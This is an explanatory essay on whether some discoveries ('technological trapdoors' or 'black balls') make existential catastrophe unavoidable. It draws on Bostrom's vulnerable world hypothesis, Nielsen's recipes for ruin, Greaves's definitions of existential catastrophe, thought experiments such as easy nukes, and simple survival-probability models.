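# Technological trapdoors: whether some discoveries make existential catastrophe unavoidable

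## What a technological trapdoor is

A technological trapdoor is a discovery that leads to existential catastrophe and that nobody can safely undo. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) likens human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People are good at drawing balls but cannot put them back. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

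Most writers on the subject call this kind of discovery a "black ball". The terms differ slightly, because a black ball destroys a civilization but does not necessarily end the whole human future, as a trapdoor does. Both terms apply only if the civilization that made the discovery is among those destroyed. European ships and weapons do not qualify, because they ended many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia but Europe survived. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly to include scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people.

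### Three claims about dangerous discoveries

People who worry about trapdoors tend to believe that such a discovery is possible, that someone will make it if research continues, and that catastrophe will then follow. These are separate claims, but someone who argues for one can easily believe they have shown all three.

Whether a technological trapdoor is possible depends only partly on physics. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls such technologies "recipes for ruin". He at first thought their existence depended only on the laws of physics and the technology a civilization already has, but he later abandoned that view. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic, for example, depends a great deal on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it, which is an accident of evolutionary history. The same discovery might therefore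 be a trapdoor in one world or century but pose no such danger in another.

A discovery can be possible without anyone ever making it. Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball in the urn and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". This is true if someone keeps drawing blindly from a finite urn, but research is not quite like that. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the premise that technological development continues is ambiguous, because development might continue while people identify the black balls and avoid drawing them.

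Bostrom has described two different possibilities for whether catastrophe follows such a discovery. The older and bleaker one appears in *Where Are They?* (Bostrom 2008), which tries to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations. He thought it "not farfetched" that there is a technology which virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations discover, and whose discovery almost always leads to existential disaster. A hazard that spared even a few civilizations could not explain the empty sky, because a single survivor might colonise the galaxy. This version does not include the possibility that better institutions could prevent the disaster. It is also only a conjecture, and Bostrom did not show that any particular technology behaves this way.

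Bostrom's phrase "invariably or by default" covers two kinds of trapdoor. A *strict* trapdoor is a discovery that leads to catastrophe whatever anyone does afterwards. A *conditional* trapdoor leads to catastrophe unless institutions change in ways they never have before. The only protection against a strict trapdoor is not to make the discovery. With a conditional one, people can also prepare for the discovery or act quickly after it, so the argument becomes one about politics rather than physics and biology.

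### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 hypothesis is about the conditional kind. The loose version, that the urn contains at least one black ball, covers only the claim about possibility. The careful version, which also covers the other two claims, is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

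The present world is more or less in that condition. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, especially where vital security interests are involved. Motives vary too, as many people and governments want money, power or comfort, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

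Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of a government above states. Bostrom's notion also includes states' limited control over individuals. Even well-run states that try hard to stop murder fail to prevent some, and society survives this because one murderer can do only so much harm. The same failures would matter far more if individuals had much greater destructive power. Nielsen remarks that limited policing and limited governance both describe a civilization by what it lacks, and this makes it rather unclear what would count as escaping that condition. How much policing or coordination would be "sufficient" depends on the technology, so there is no single threshold that the world crosses once and for all.

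Bostrom states that his hypothesis "does not imply that civilization is doomed". He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. He does not claim in the paper that some inventions doom their inventors whatever they do, so it is a mistake to cite the paper for that view.

Still, for a world that has not prepared, a conditional trapdoor can be almost as hard to escape as a strict one. Bostrom imagines an unfavourable case in which a laboratory publishes a result, a blogger works out how anyone could use it for mass destruction, and only hours or days remain to respond. The institutions that could cope would take years to build, so they would help only if people had started building them earlier. "Conditional on institutional change" therefore has to mean conditional on change that arrives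 in time, which in the fastest cases means before the discovery.

The hypothesis is also weaker than it sounds in how bad "devastation" has to be. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. The first would mean about 1.2 billion deaths today, a share of humanity more than double that killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. No recorded fall in world GDP has met the economic threshold either. Even the Great Depression fell well short of it, since estimates put the drop in global output at no more than 15 per cent, and most of the loss was made up in a few years.

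These events would be appalling, but humanity might well recover from them. Bostrom chose a low threshold because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change, and people might accept a good deal of change to avoid a disaster well short of extinction. For the worst cases he names a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis (x-VWH), which holds that at some level of technology an existential catastrophe occurs by default.

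Trapdoors belong with x-VWH, which more or less implies the ordinary hypothesis but is not implied by it. If a technology let small groups kill a billion people and the survivors then rebuilt, it would confirm the ordinary hypothesis without being a trapdoor. Bostrom says he is not confident that the hypothesis is false, but he is referring to the weaker version, so his remark doesn't automatically apply to the stronger one.

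Nielsen gives a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis: humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its end near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. He deliberately does not make this the plain negation of Bostrom's hypothesis. There is a continuum of views between the two, and someone who gives a trapdoor a one-in-five chance holds neither.

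### When the catastrophe happens

Suppose someone makes a discovery after which extinction is certain but still forty years away. Whether the existential catastrophe has already happened depends on how the term is defined, and the definitions in use differ.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the standard account, in which a risk is existential if the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be extremely horrible, but he classed it as endurable rather than existential because humanity could eventually recover.

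"Potential" is hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) rejects defining humanity's potential as the best future still open to it. In her example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and advanced technology makes it very likely to last until humans die out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that someone overthrows it. The best possible future is still open, so potential in this sense has barely dropped. Yet the takeover is surely the sort of event that the concept of existential catastrophe is meant to cover.

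She prefers to talk directly about value, and there are two main ways of doing so. One can define an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning value actually lost. Then nobody can be sure at the time whether a given event qualifies. If rebels bring the regime down after ten years, it was not an existential catastrophe after all. Or one can count *expected* value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Leaving aside a further requirement that the loss be permanent, an event C then counts if

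E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

Here V is the value of the future and p is the set of probabilities before the event. The term p_C is p adjusted to suppose that C happens, and p_X is p adjusted to suppose that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. The fraction α has to be large. Greaves suggests 90 per cent and thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

If immediate extinction has a value of 0, the future as it looked before the takeover has a value of 100, and life under the regime adds almost nothing, then a 1 per cent chance of escape leaves an expected value of about 1. The takeover therefore causes a loss of about 99 per cent and counts as an existential catastrophe on the day it occurs.

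A strict trapdoor fits the same pattern, but without the 1 per cent. On the expected-value definition, the existential catastrophe happens when the trapdoor is discovered, even though everyone is still alive. The philosopher Toby Ord dates slow catastrophes in a similar way. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he writes that actions now might "all but lock in" a future climate disaster, and that the time of those actions could be the time of the existential catastrophe. His estimates for the next hundred years also concern when the point of no return is reached, rather than when the last person dies.

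Conditional trapdoors are harder to classify. If there is a 40 per cent chance that institutions change in time to save everything, the discovery destroys 60 per cent of expected value. That makes it an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent, but not if α is 90 per cent. This seems tolerable, since the concept was never sharp, but it means two people can agree on every fact about a discovery and still disagree about whether it was itself an existential catastrophe.

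Greaves also distinguishes an event that makes things bad from one that reveals they are already bad. In her example of a secret lock-in, a dictatorship is permanent from the start, but only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out, its expectations for the future collapse, and a careless definition would count that revelation as the catastrophe. She avoids this by adjusting the probabilities only for what an event causes, not for what it is evidence of. Likewise, a paper proving that last year's invention was a trapdoor would lower our expectations, but the catastrophe would still be the invention.

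The first complication is whose probabilities to use. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that the available evidence supports. If nobody has reason to suspect the new technique, then on that evidence "the discovery of this technique" barely lowers expected value, while "the discovery of a strict trapdoor" lowers it to almost nothing, even though both phrases describe the same event. Her alternative is to use objective chances of the everyday kind, like the chance that a fair coin lands heads. The discovery then counts whatever anyone knows, but this approach requires saying which level of description fixes the chances. The second complication is that a loss people already expect lowers expected value little when it happens. If a strict trapdoor were certain to open one day, the future's expected value would already have been low, and no single discovery would reduce it much. Calling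 a discovery a catastrophe in this sense therefore presupposes that it might not have happened.

### Discovery, spread, possession and use

Before a discovery can cause a disaster, the knowledge usually has to spread, someone has to acquire the materials and skill, and someone has to act. Nuclear weapons show that one step does not always lead to the next. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb over the objections of the US Department of Energy. Yet at the time of Bostrom's paper only nine states had nuclear weapons, largely because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and partly because of treaties. No state has used one in war since 1945.

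Strict trapdoors look rare once the steps are laid out like this. If a disaster requires somebody to build a device and set it off, people could prevent it by all refraining. Even if they are very unlikely to do so, that possibility makes the trapdoor conditional. A strict trapdoor leaves no room for refraining. The clearest case is an experiment whose first run both makes the discovery and starts an unstoppable process. If someone worked out the danger on paper beforehand, the disaster would still be avoidable.

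Conditional trapdoors close later, and at different steps. If anyone could assemble a weapon from household materials, whoever learns the method in effect possesses the weapon, so the trapdoor closes when the knowledge spreads. Secrecy may delay this, but Bostrom considers it at best a stopgap, because others will make the discovery independently. If the method needs scarce materials or rare skill, the knowledge can be public for decades, and the trapdoor closes only when possession spreads. Bostrom expects that some dangerous techniques would at first be usable only by specialists in a certain type of laboratory, perhaps for several years. Screening those specialists during that period would make a real difference and allow more time for other measures.

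A weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first can lead to catastrophe even if it has only a few owners. The danger point comes when rivals have it and each has reason to fear the other. Other technologies, such as those that pollute, do harm through the combined small acts of very many people. Owning them is harmless, and so is using them for a while. That trapdoor closes when the accumulated damage becomes too great to recover from, which may happen without any clear sign.

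Bostrom speaks of vulnerabilities opening and closing. A vulnerability opens when someone makes the dangerous discovery and closes when the danger has gone, whereas a trapdoor closes when there is no longer a way back. A vulnerability can close because a defence becomes affordable, or because technology regresses so far that nobody can make the weapon any more. Even leaving aside the harm it would do, regress is an unreliable remedy, because ready-made warheads could outlast the industry that built them and a recovering civilization might rediscover the method. If no defence is possible and technology doesn't regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

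A permanent vulnerability need not lead to catastrophe, because institutions may change enough to prevent it, which Bostrom calls stabilisation. Those institutions have to keep working for as long as the weapon remains possible and the knowledge remains in circulation. A short-lived vulnerability can also be enough to cause catastrophe. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom expected one from molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. He thought a self-replicating robot that eats the biosphere would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, and concluded that there would probably be "a period of vulnerability" between the two. A defence developed a few years later would not help if the catastrophe came during that period.

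## Thought experiments about inventions that destroy their inventors

Nobody has seen a technological trapdoor destroy a whole civilization, so people study the possibility through thought experiments. Bostrom's best-known one, "easy nukes", starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, on which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Bostrom then imagines that a bomb had needed no plutonium or enriched uranium, only a battery to send a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

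### Easy nukes

Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret, but other physicists are bound to have the same idea. If he asks them to stop publishing without giving a reason, few will listen, but giving the reason would spread the secret. (The real Szilard did ask his colleagues to keep quiet, with partial success.) Even if they all agree, the rest of physics keeps advancing, and before long an inventive student can work out the missing result.

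In the thought experiment, Szilard goes to Einstein, and they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without giving the secret away. Universities close their physics departments, and groups of dismissed researchers wonder what the danger could be. Some work it out. A few of them tell a colleague to show that they know, and another, who thinks the ban is wrong, publishes on principle. Spies and careless employees also leak the secret, and scientists abroad discover it independently.

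The ban fails largely because of the number of people involved. If n people know a secret and each independently has a probability p of revealing it, the probability that it gets out is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 500 people and a 1 per cent chance each, the probability is over 99 per cent, even if none of them is malicious. In another paper, Bostrom and his co-authors call one version of this the "unilateralist's curse": when many well-meaning people can each act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefit of acting decides for everyone.

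The remaining option is to confiscate the glass, metal and batteries. Governments might find the political will for this after a few cities are destroyed, but metal is in almost everything. They could ban glassmaking, but broken panes would remain for decades, and people would hide batteries before the police came for them. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens would keep destroying cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors leave the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put a bomb together from the ruins.

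Even then the danger would remain. People would remember how the bomb works and pass it on, so their descendants would have it again as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and generators. If they forgot, new physicists would rediscover it. This lasting danger makes the story a candidate for a trapdoor and more than a terrible war. Humanity might recover from losing several hundred cities, but a world that can never again safely have electricity has probably lost most of its future's potential value. By that standard, even the optimistic version is an existential catastrophe if it lasts.

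The obstacle to making nuclear weapons is the fissile material. Nielsen points out that the energy they release is cheap by comparison. The energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The American B83 bomb, with a yield of up to 1.2 megatonnes, costs even less, at roughly $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars.

### Four ways to ruin a civilization

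Bostrom uses easy nukes to illustrate what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would want to use it, will very probably devastate civilization. If enough people can build the bomb, some of them will belong to this group. Deterrence does little against someone who is willing to die, and shrinking the residual helps little unless it falls close to zero. Nearly every attempt therefore has to be stopped before it succeeds, which would take far better preventive policing than any state has now.

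How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage each use does. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people can make one bulky device of a few kilotonnes in a year. Terrorism would become considerably worse, but most cities would probably survive, so this may not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team can spend a year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. Bostrom thinks civilization would then probably last only a few years. Groups willing to try have existed, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

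His threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths, which would take 1,200 attacks that each killed a million people, or one release of a bad enough pathogen. The 1,200 attackers in the first case would not need to know of each other. A weapon that each of them could use alone would be much more dangerous than one that required them to conspire, because a conspiracy of 1,200 people to end civilization would be very hard to keep together.

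In a Type-2a vulnerability, "safe first strike", a technology gives a few powerful states a reason to use the weapons they hold, without making destruction any easier. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, and missile submarines made this much more secure, so neither side could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, one explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider area, and missile launches are very hard to detect. Whoever struck first would be relatively unharmed. Each side would know that the other knew this, and fear alone could start a war that neither wanted. The scenario is not entirely remote, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a time when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

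Better policing inside each country would not help here, because the states themselves do the damage. They would need a way to make agreements that hold even when breaking them is tempting. Friendlier relations between governments would also help. Bostrom remarks that the scenario would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few governments is hard, but it is easier than reforming every potential mass murderer.

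In a Type-2b vulnerability, no single actor can do much harm, but billions of people each do something slightly damaging because it is cheap or convenient, and together their actions devastate civilization. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. Fossil fuels might also be cheaper and clean energy harder to develop, and the warming might not become obvious until it was too late.

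Ordinary motives would be enough to cause a catastrophe if an action saved each person a fraction of their annual income but devastated civilization once half the world's population took it. Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, this would help only with technologies whose private benefit lay between 1 and 2 per cent. A state with perfect surveillance could enforce any environmental law it liked, but enough states would still have to adopt the law.

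In the remaining type, Type-0, careful people can cause a catastrophe by misjudging a risk, without bad motives or a conflict of interest. In "surprising strangelets", a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Bostrom says that physicists have analyzed this risk and judged it negligible, and that a disaster would more likely result from a hidden flaw in their analysis than from bad luck.

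He considers a more familiar example, in which the first atomic test ignites the atmosphere, but finds it a less clear Type-0 case. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had put the risk at 1 per cent and needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Rivalry would then have caused the disaster, making it a Type-2a case. In a true Type-0 case, people would proceed even if they could coordinate perfectly, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

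Stronger government would therefore not be enough by itself, because a well-run world government might approve the same experiment. People would have to find the error before running the experiment, or decide that some experiments are not worth running even when the calculations suggest they are safe. One laboratory's caution achieves little if less cautious ones soon run the experiment. Bostrom's definition of Type-0, unlike those of his other three types, does not mention the semi-anarchic default condition. If any strict trapdoors exist, they are most likely to be Type-0.

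### What an imagined catastrophe can prove

The "easy nukes" thought experiment shows that a trapdoor is coherent. It also makes a good case that secrecy, bans and confiscation would all have failed if a nuclear explosion could be made with glass, metal and a battery. It gives no reason to think that physics ever allows such easy destruction, and no arrangement of those materials actually produces a nuclear explosion.

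Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". This is plausible if it means that nobody in 1930 had evidence to rule out an easy bomb, and it is a fair warning about what we cannot rule out today. But it does not follow that there was ever an objective chance of an easy bomb, since the relevant physics was the same before and after Szilard's walk. Ćirković objects that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science. Even if he is right, one can still think that a civilization takes a risk when it does not know what it will discover next.

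An imagined world may also be impossible in ways its author has not noticed. Bostrom points out one such problem in his own "worse global warming" scenario. Carbon dioxide stood at around 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, against about 410 when he wrote, so if the climate were as sensitive as the scenario requires, complex life, including the humans who burn coal, might never have evolved. He suggests a less remote version in which the warming comes from an industrial compound that hardly occurs in nature. Chlorofluorocarbons, for instance, are potent greenhouse gases, and industry might have found far more uses for them than it did.

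Nielsen tries to do better by building a vulnerable world out of known chemistry. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coating of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide normally smothers fire, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then someone learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium burns so hot that it breaks down the carbon dioxide and frees more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sands. The inhabitants would have thought this absurd before they understood the chemistry.

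This is a better argument than easy nukes because it needs no new laws of physics. It is still a sketch, and Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. It is also unclear how the planet could have gone through its long history without lightning or a meteorite setting it alight. If it could not have, no civilization would ever find itself on such a planet.

People sometimes use the same reasoning to argue that Earth is safe. If there were an easy way to turn all the planet's water into a deadly solid, like the "ice-nine" of Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, it would surely have happened by chance already. Nielsen thinks this argument has some force but doesn't account for the difference between accident and design. Billions of years of random jostling have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, and someone who understood water deeply would not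 search at random. Earth's survival is therefore fairly good evidence against dangers that nature would often have produced by itself, but much weaker evidence against devices that only a designer would assemble.

We also shouldn't rely on our sense of what is obviously impossible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said of the atomic bomb that it "will never go off", and claimed to speak as an expert in explosives. He was competent, but he was reasoning from the explosives he knew. His mistake shows that expert disbelief is weak evidence against a trapdoor, though it doesn't suggest that one exists.

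### Objections to the urn

The urn metaphor makes catastrophe look more certain than the thought experiments do. If each draw has the same independent chance q of producing a black ball, the chance of surviving n draws is (1 − q)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, however small q is. If q is one in a thousand, a civilization has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand draws and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five thousand.

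But inventions change the risks of later inventions. Medicine has made some possible pandemics less dangerous than they would have been a century ago, which in effect lightens some of the balls still in the urn. If the risk q starts at 1 per cent and each invention halves the risk of the next, the chance of ever drawing a black ball stays below 2 per cent, even over infinitely many draws. Nothing suggests that risk falls that fast, but the example shows that endless invention does not by itself guarantee disaster.

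A defender of rapid progress can go further by supposing that every dangerous invention has an antidote somewhere in the urn, such as cheap vaccines for an engineered virus, or vehicles that let people live too far apart for easy nukes to kill many at once. In the simplest case, the urn holds only one black ball and its antidote. Drawing them one at a time carries an even chance of drawing the black ball first, but drawing both together removes that risk. On this view, the world should have as many inventors as possible, all working as fast as they can.

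The argument leaves out the delay between discovering an antidote and being protected by it. If people learned tomorrow how to make both a lethal virus and its vaccine, one release could spread the virus, but vaccinating everyone would take billions of doses. Faster research shortens the delay if the defence is a certain number of inventions behind the threat, but it helps much less if the delay comes from building factories and running clinics. An antidote is also no use against a Type-0 accident that is over before anyone can respond.

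Some black balls may also have no antidote. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls a dangerous recipe "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against, regardless of the environment and what other technologies exist. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be dominant, though he finds that implausible. He takes more seriously the possibility of a self-replicating machine that is easy to create and hard to stop. The case for racing ahead depends on no dominant recipe being within reach, which nobody has shown.

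Ćirković objects to the randomness of the urn, which he thinks suits philosophical thought experiments but gives only a very crude picture of the real world. Even a technology that may look like a flash of genius has to be developed, tested and improved, and each step usually builds on existing technologies. We should therefore be able to foresee some of what lies ahead, and he proposes mapping it. He also thinks Bostrom has put the anarchy in the wrong place, by worrying about who controls a finished weapon while taking for granted the disorderly process that produces it. A critic could answer that the technologies nobody foresees are those only faintly connected to present knowledge, and Ćirković admits this difficulty.

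Bostrom himself concedes much of this, in a passage that Ćirković mentions only in a footnote, as a "mild deviation". If the colour of each ball came as a complete surprise, Bostrom says, it would make no sense to try to develop safer technologies first. So he gives the balls textures that hint at their colour. He ties some of them together with strings or elastic bands, so that pulling one out drags others along. He makes the urn tubular, since some inventions must come before others and no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors who jostle for "gold and glory, and citations".

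This answers the charge that he takes the crude urn literally. Of the changes, textures and a tubular shape are reassuring because they give people warning and time, but strings are worrying because a harmless discovery may bring a dangerous one with it. The mathematician John von Neumann thought this was the normal case, and wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". The crowd is also worrying, since a warning is of little use if some prospector ignores it.

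Nielsen suspects that most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are exponentially many of them and no amount of intelligence could search them all. A black ball, meaning a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, might therefore never be drawn from the urn. This is less comforting for weapons, because people look for those on purpose.

### Recipes for ruin and the Friendly World Hypothesis

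In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, Nielsen (2023) asks what dangerous things a person could make with the help of an oracle that understands all possible science and technology. His "recipes for ruin" are simple, inexpensive instructions that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow, and that would do catastrophic damage to humanity. The idea is narrower than Bostrom's typology because it covers easy nukes and bio-doom but leaves out a first strike that only a superpower could launch and pollution that takes billions of people to produce.

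Nielsen thinks people will probably discover such recipes one day if research continues under present institutions. For most of his life he assumed the opposite, which he now calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. He admits that he changed his mind partly on intuition. Physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, so they expect more surprises from nature, whereas economists have little feeling for this and tend to find the danger far-fetched. He adds that many of the firmest believers got their intuitions from science fiction, where a good story does not have to be true, so neither side's confidence counts for much without evidence.

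No experiment could settle which hypothesis is true, because both concern all the technologies humanity might reach, in whatever combinations. Even if someone discovered a cheap way to kill everybody, that would not show whether the discovery had been nearly inevitable. But Nielsen holds that evidence can make one hypothesis more plausible than the other.

The Friendly World Hypothesis would gain support if mass destruction continued to require scarce materials or large, skilled teams, as nuclear weapons do, or if broad defences became cheap enough to deploy everywhere in advance. Some historical evidence already supports it. Individuals have become far more powerful over the past four centuries, yet Nielsen notes that violence between them has declined, which he says is commonly explained by better institutions and stronger social norms. Countries have also dealt with threats such as the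 ozone hole by agreeing to act once they understood them.

These successes depended on having time to respond. After Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, the country could grieve and reconsider its laws and policing. A society cannot learn in that way from an attack that destroys it. Nielsen therefore doubts that responding after harm occurs would be enough if individuals could easily make a sufficiently powerful weapon. The long record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe it if an earlier invention had killed everyone.

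The vulnerable-world view would gain support if the skill and money needed to cause mass death kept falling faster than the cost of defence. It would gain more support from the discovery of a physical or biological process that starts small, spreads by itself and resists every known defence. Nielsen finds partial precedents in the Earth's past, including fire and the rise of photosynthesis, which filled the air with oxygen and killed most organisms then alive. These show that a small beginning can transform a planet, but the oxygen built up very slowly and nobody could have used it as a weapon. He also notes that easily discovered, dominant recipes for catastrophe would help to explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations, though so would the simpler possibility that they hardly ever arise.

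Public evidence about recipes for ruin is also probably incomplete, because anyone who found one would have good reason to keep it secret. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way of making a crude nuclear bomb "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". According to Nielsen, a physicist named Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design for himself, although the bomb still needed plutonium.

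## How long a civilization lasts when many can destroy it

If a recipe for ruin became widely known, the time a civilization had left would depend on how many people could follow it and how likely each of them was to do so. Suppose N people can each cause the catastrophe, and each does so in any given year with probability p. If they act independently, the chance that none of them causes it is (1 − p)^N, so the risk for the year is

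1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance that a shared secret gets out follows the same formula. The chance of surviving T years is (1 − p)^(NT), or about e^(−NpT) when p is small. The median survival time is therefore about 0.69/(Np) years. These are the results when p is one in a million:

| People able to cause the catastrophe | Risk per year | Median survival | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
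| 1,000 | 0.1% | 690 years | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 69 years | 37% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 7 years | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 8 months | effectively zero |

The probability p covers both trying and succeeding. If the police stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, p would fall a hundredfold, and a million capable people would pose no more risk than ten thousand would without police.

Nobody has measured p, and one in a million is just a convenient figure. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but that is a share of the population, whereas p is a yearly rate. If one person in a million permanently wants to end civilization, a random group of a million people has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. In the other 37 per cent of cases, nobody in the group wants to act, and that remains true in later years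 unless new people gain the ability or existing ones change their minds.

### When people do not act independently

People read the same news and live through the same wars, so their actions are not fully independent. Suppose p is zero in nine years out of ten and ten in a million in the other year, when some ideology or crisis takes hold. The average is still one in a million. But with a million capable people, the yearly risk drops from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, because the attempts cluster in the bad years and a single success is enough to destroy the civilization. Even at this lower risk, it will probably be gone within seven years.

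Uncertainty about p has a different effect. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that p is always zero, and a 10 per cent chance that it is ten in a million every year. The risk in the first year is again about 10 per cent. But if a civilization survives that year, p is almost certainly zero, and the civilization may last indefinitely. The chances of long-term survival are therefore very different in the two cases, even though the average p and the first-year risk are the same.

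Imitation can raise the risk. Bostrom notes that after one attack with an easily made nuclear bomb, everyone would know that a person could destroy a city, and more people would try. This effect matters only if civilization survives the first attack, so it adds nothing to the risk from a pathogen that would kill everyone in a single release.

### Why halving the number of attackers may do little

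In the basic formula, halving a small p halves the risk. But Bostrom argues that halving the apocalyptic residual would probably cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which mass destruction becomes too easy, by only 5 or 10 per cent. His answer differs because he is uncertain how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe, while the formula treats that number as known.

Suppose R people are willing to attack with some future weapon, and K attackers are needed to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if K is no greater than R. Nobody knows K in advance, and Bostrom suggests a prior that is roughly uniform "in log space (over several orders of magnitude)". Under this prior, K is about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Similarly, if a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be about as likely to let them kill one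 million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

Halving R only helps with weapons for which K lies between R/2 and R. If the prior covers D powers of ten, the probability of that is

log₁₀(2) / D ≈ 0.30 / D.

With three powers of ten this comes to 10 per cent, and with six, 5 per cent. Bostrom does not give a value for D, but these two values reproduce his figures. The results are in percentage points, and they equal the proportional cut in risk only if R was large enough for every weapon in the range. If the risk started at 50 per cent, a fall of five points cuts it by a tenth.

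The argument depends heavily on the width of the prior. Someone with good reason to think that K lay within a single power of ten around R would expect halving the residual to remove 30 percentage points of risk. Drastic reductions also remove much more risk than modest ones. Cutting R to a hundredth removes 2/D, which is 33 points if the prior spans six powers of ten and 67 if it spans three, as long as the range extends that far below R. The same holds for policing, since catching half of all attackers has the same effect as halving their number. The argument therefore counts against mild measures of any kind and gives some support to Bostrom's view that only extremely reliable prevention would be enough.

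### Published models

John Sotos's 2017 model of civilizations with advanced biotechnology is essentially the basic formula with a constant number of dangerous people and a constant yearly probability for each. The expected lifetime is then at most 1/(Np). Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to inform the biotechnology parameter and assumed values for the psychological and social one. The model gives human civilization a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. This is unsurprising given the table above, where 10,000 people with a yearly probability of one in a million each give a median of 69 years.

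Joshua Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had made the bolder claim that every species that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills them all. Under the formula, this can hold for every species only if the risk is high everywhere. If a species needs 200 years to settle beyond its home planet, Np must be at least 0.07 for fewer than one species in a million to succeed. That would mean 70,000 capable people on every such planet for the whole 200 years, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing the catastrophe.

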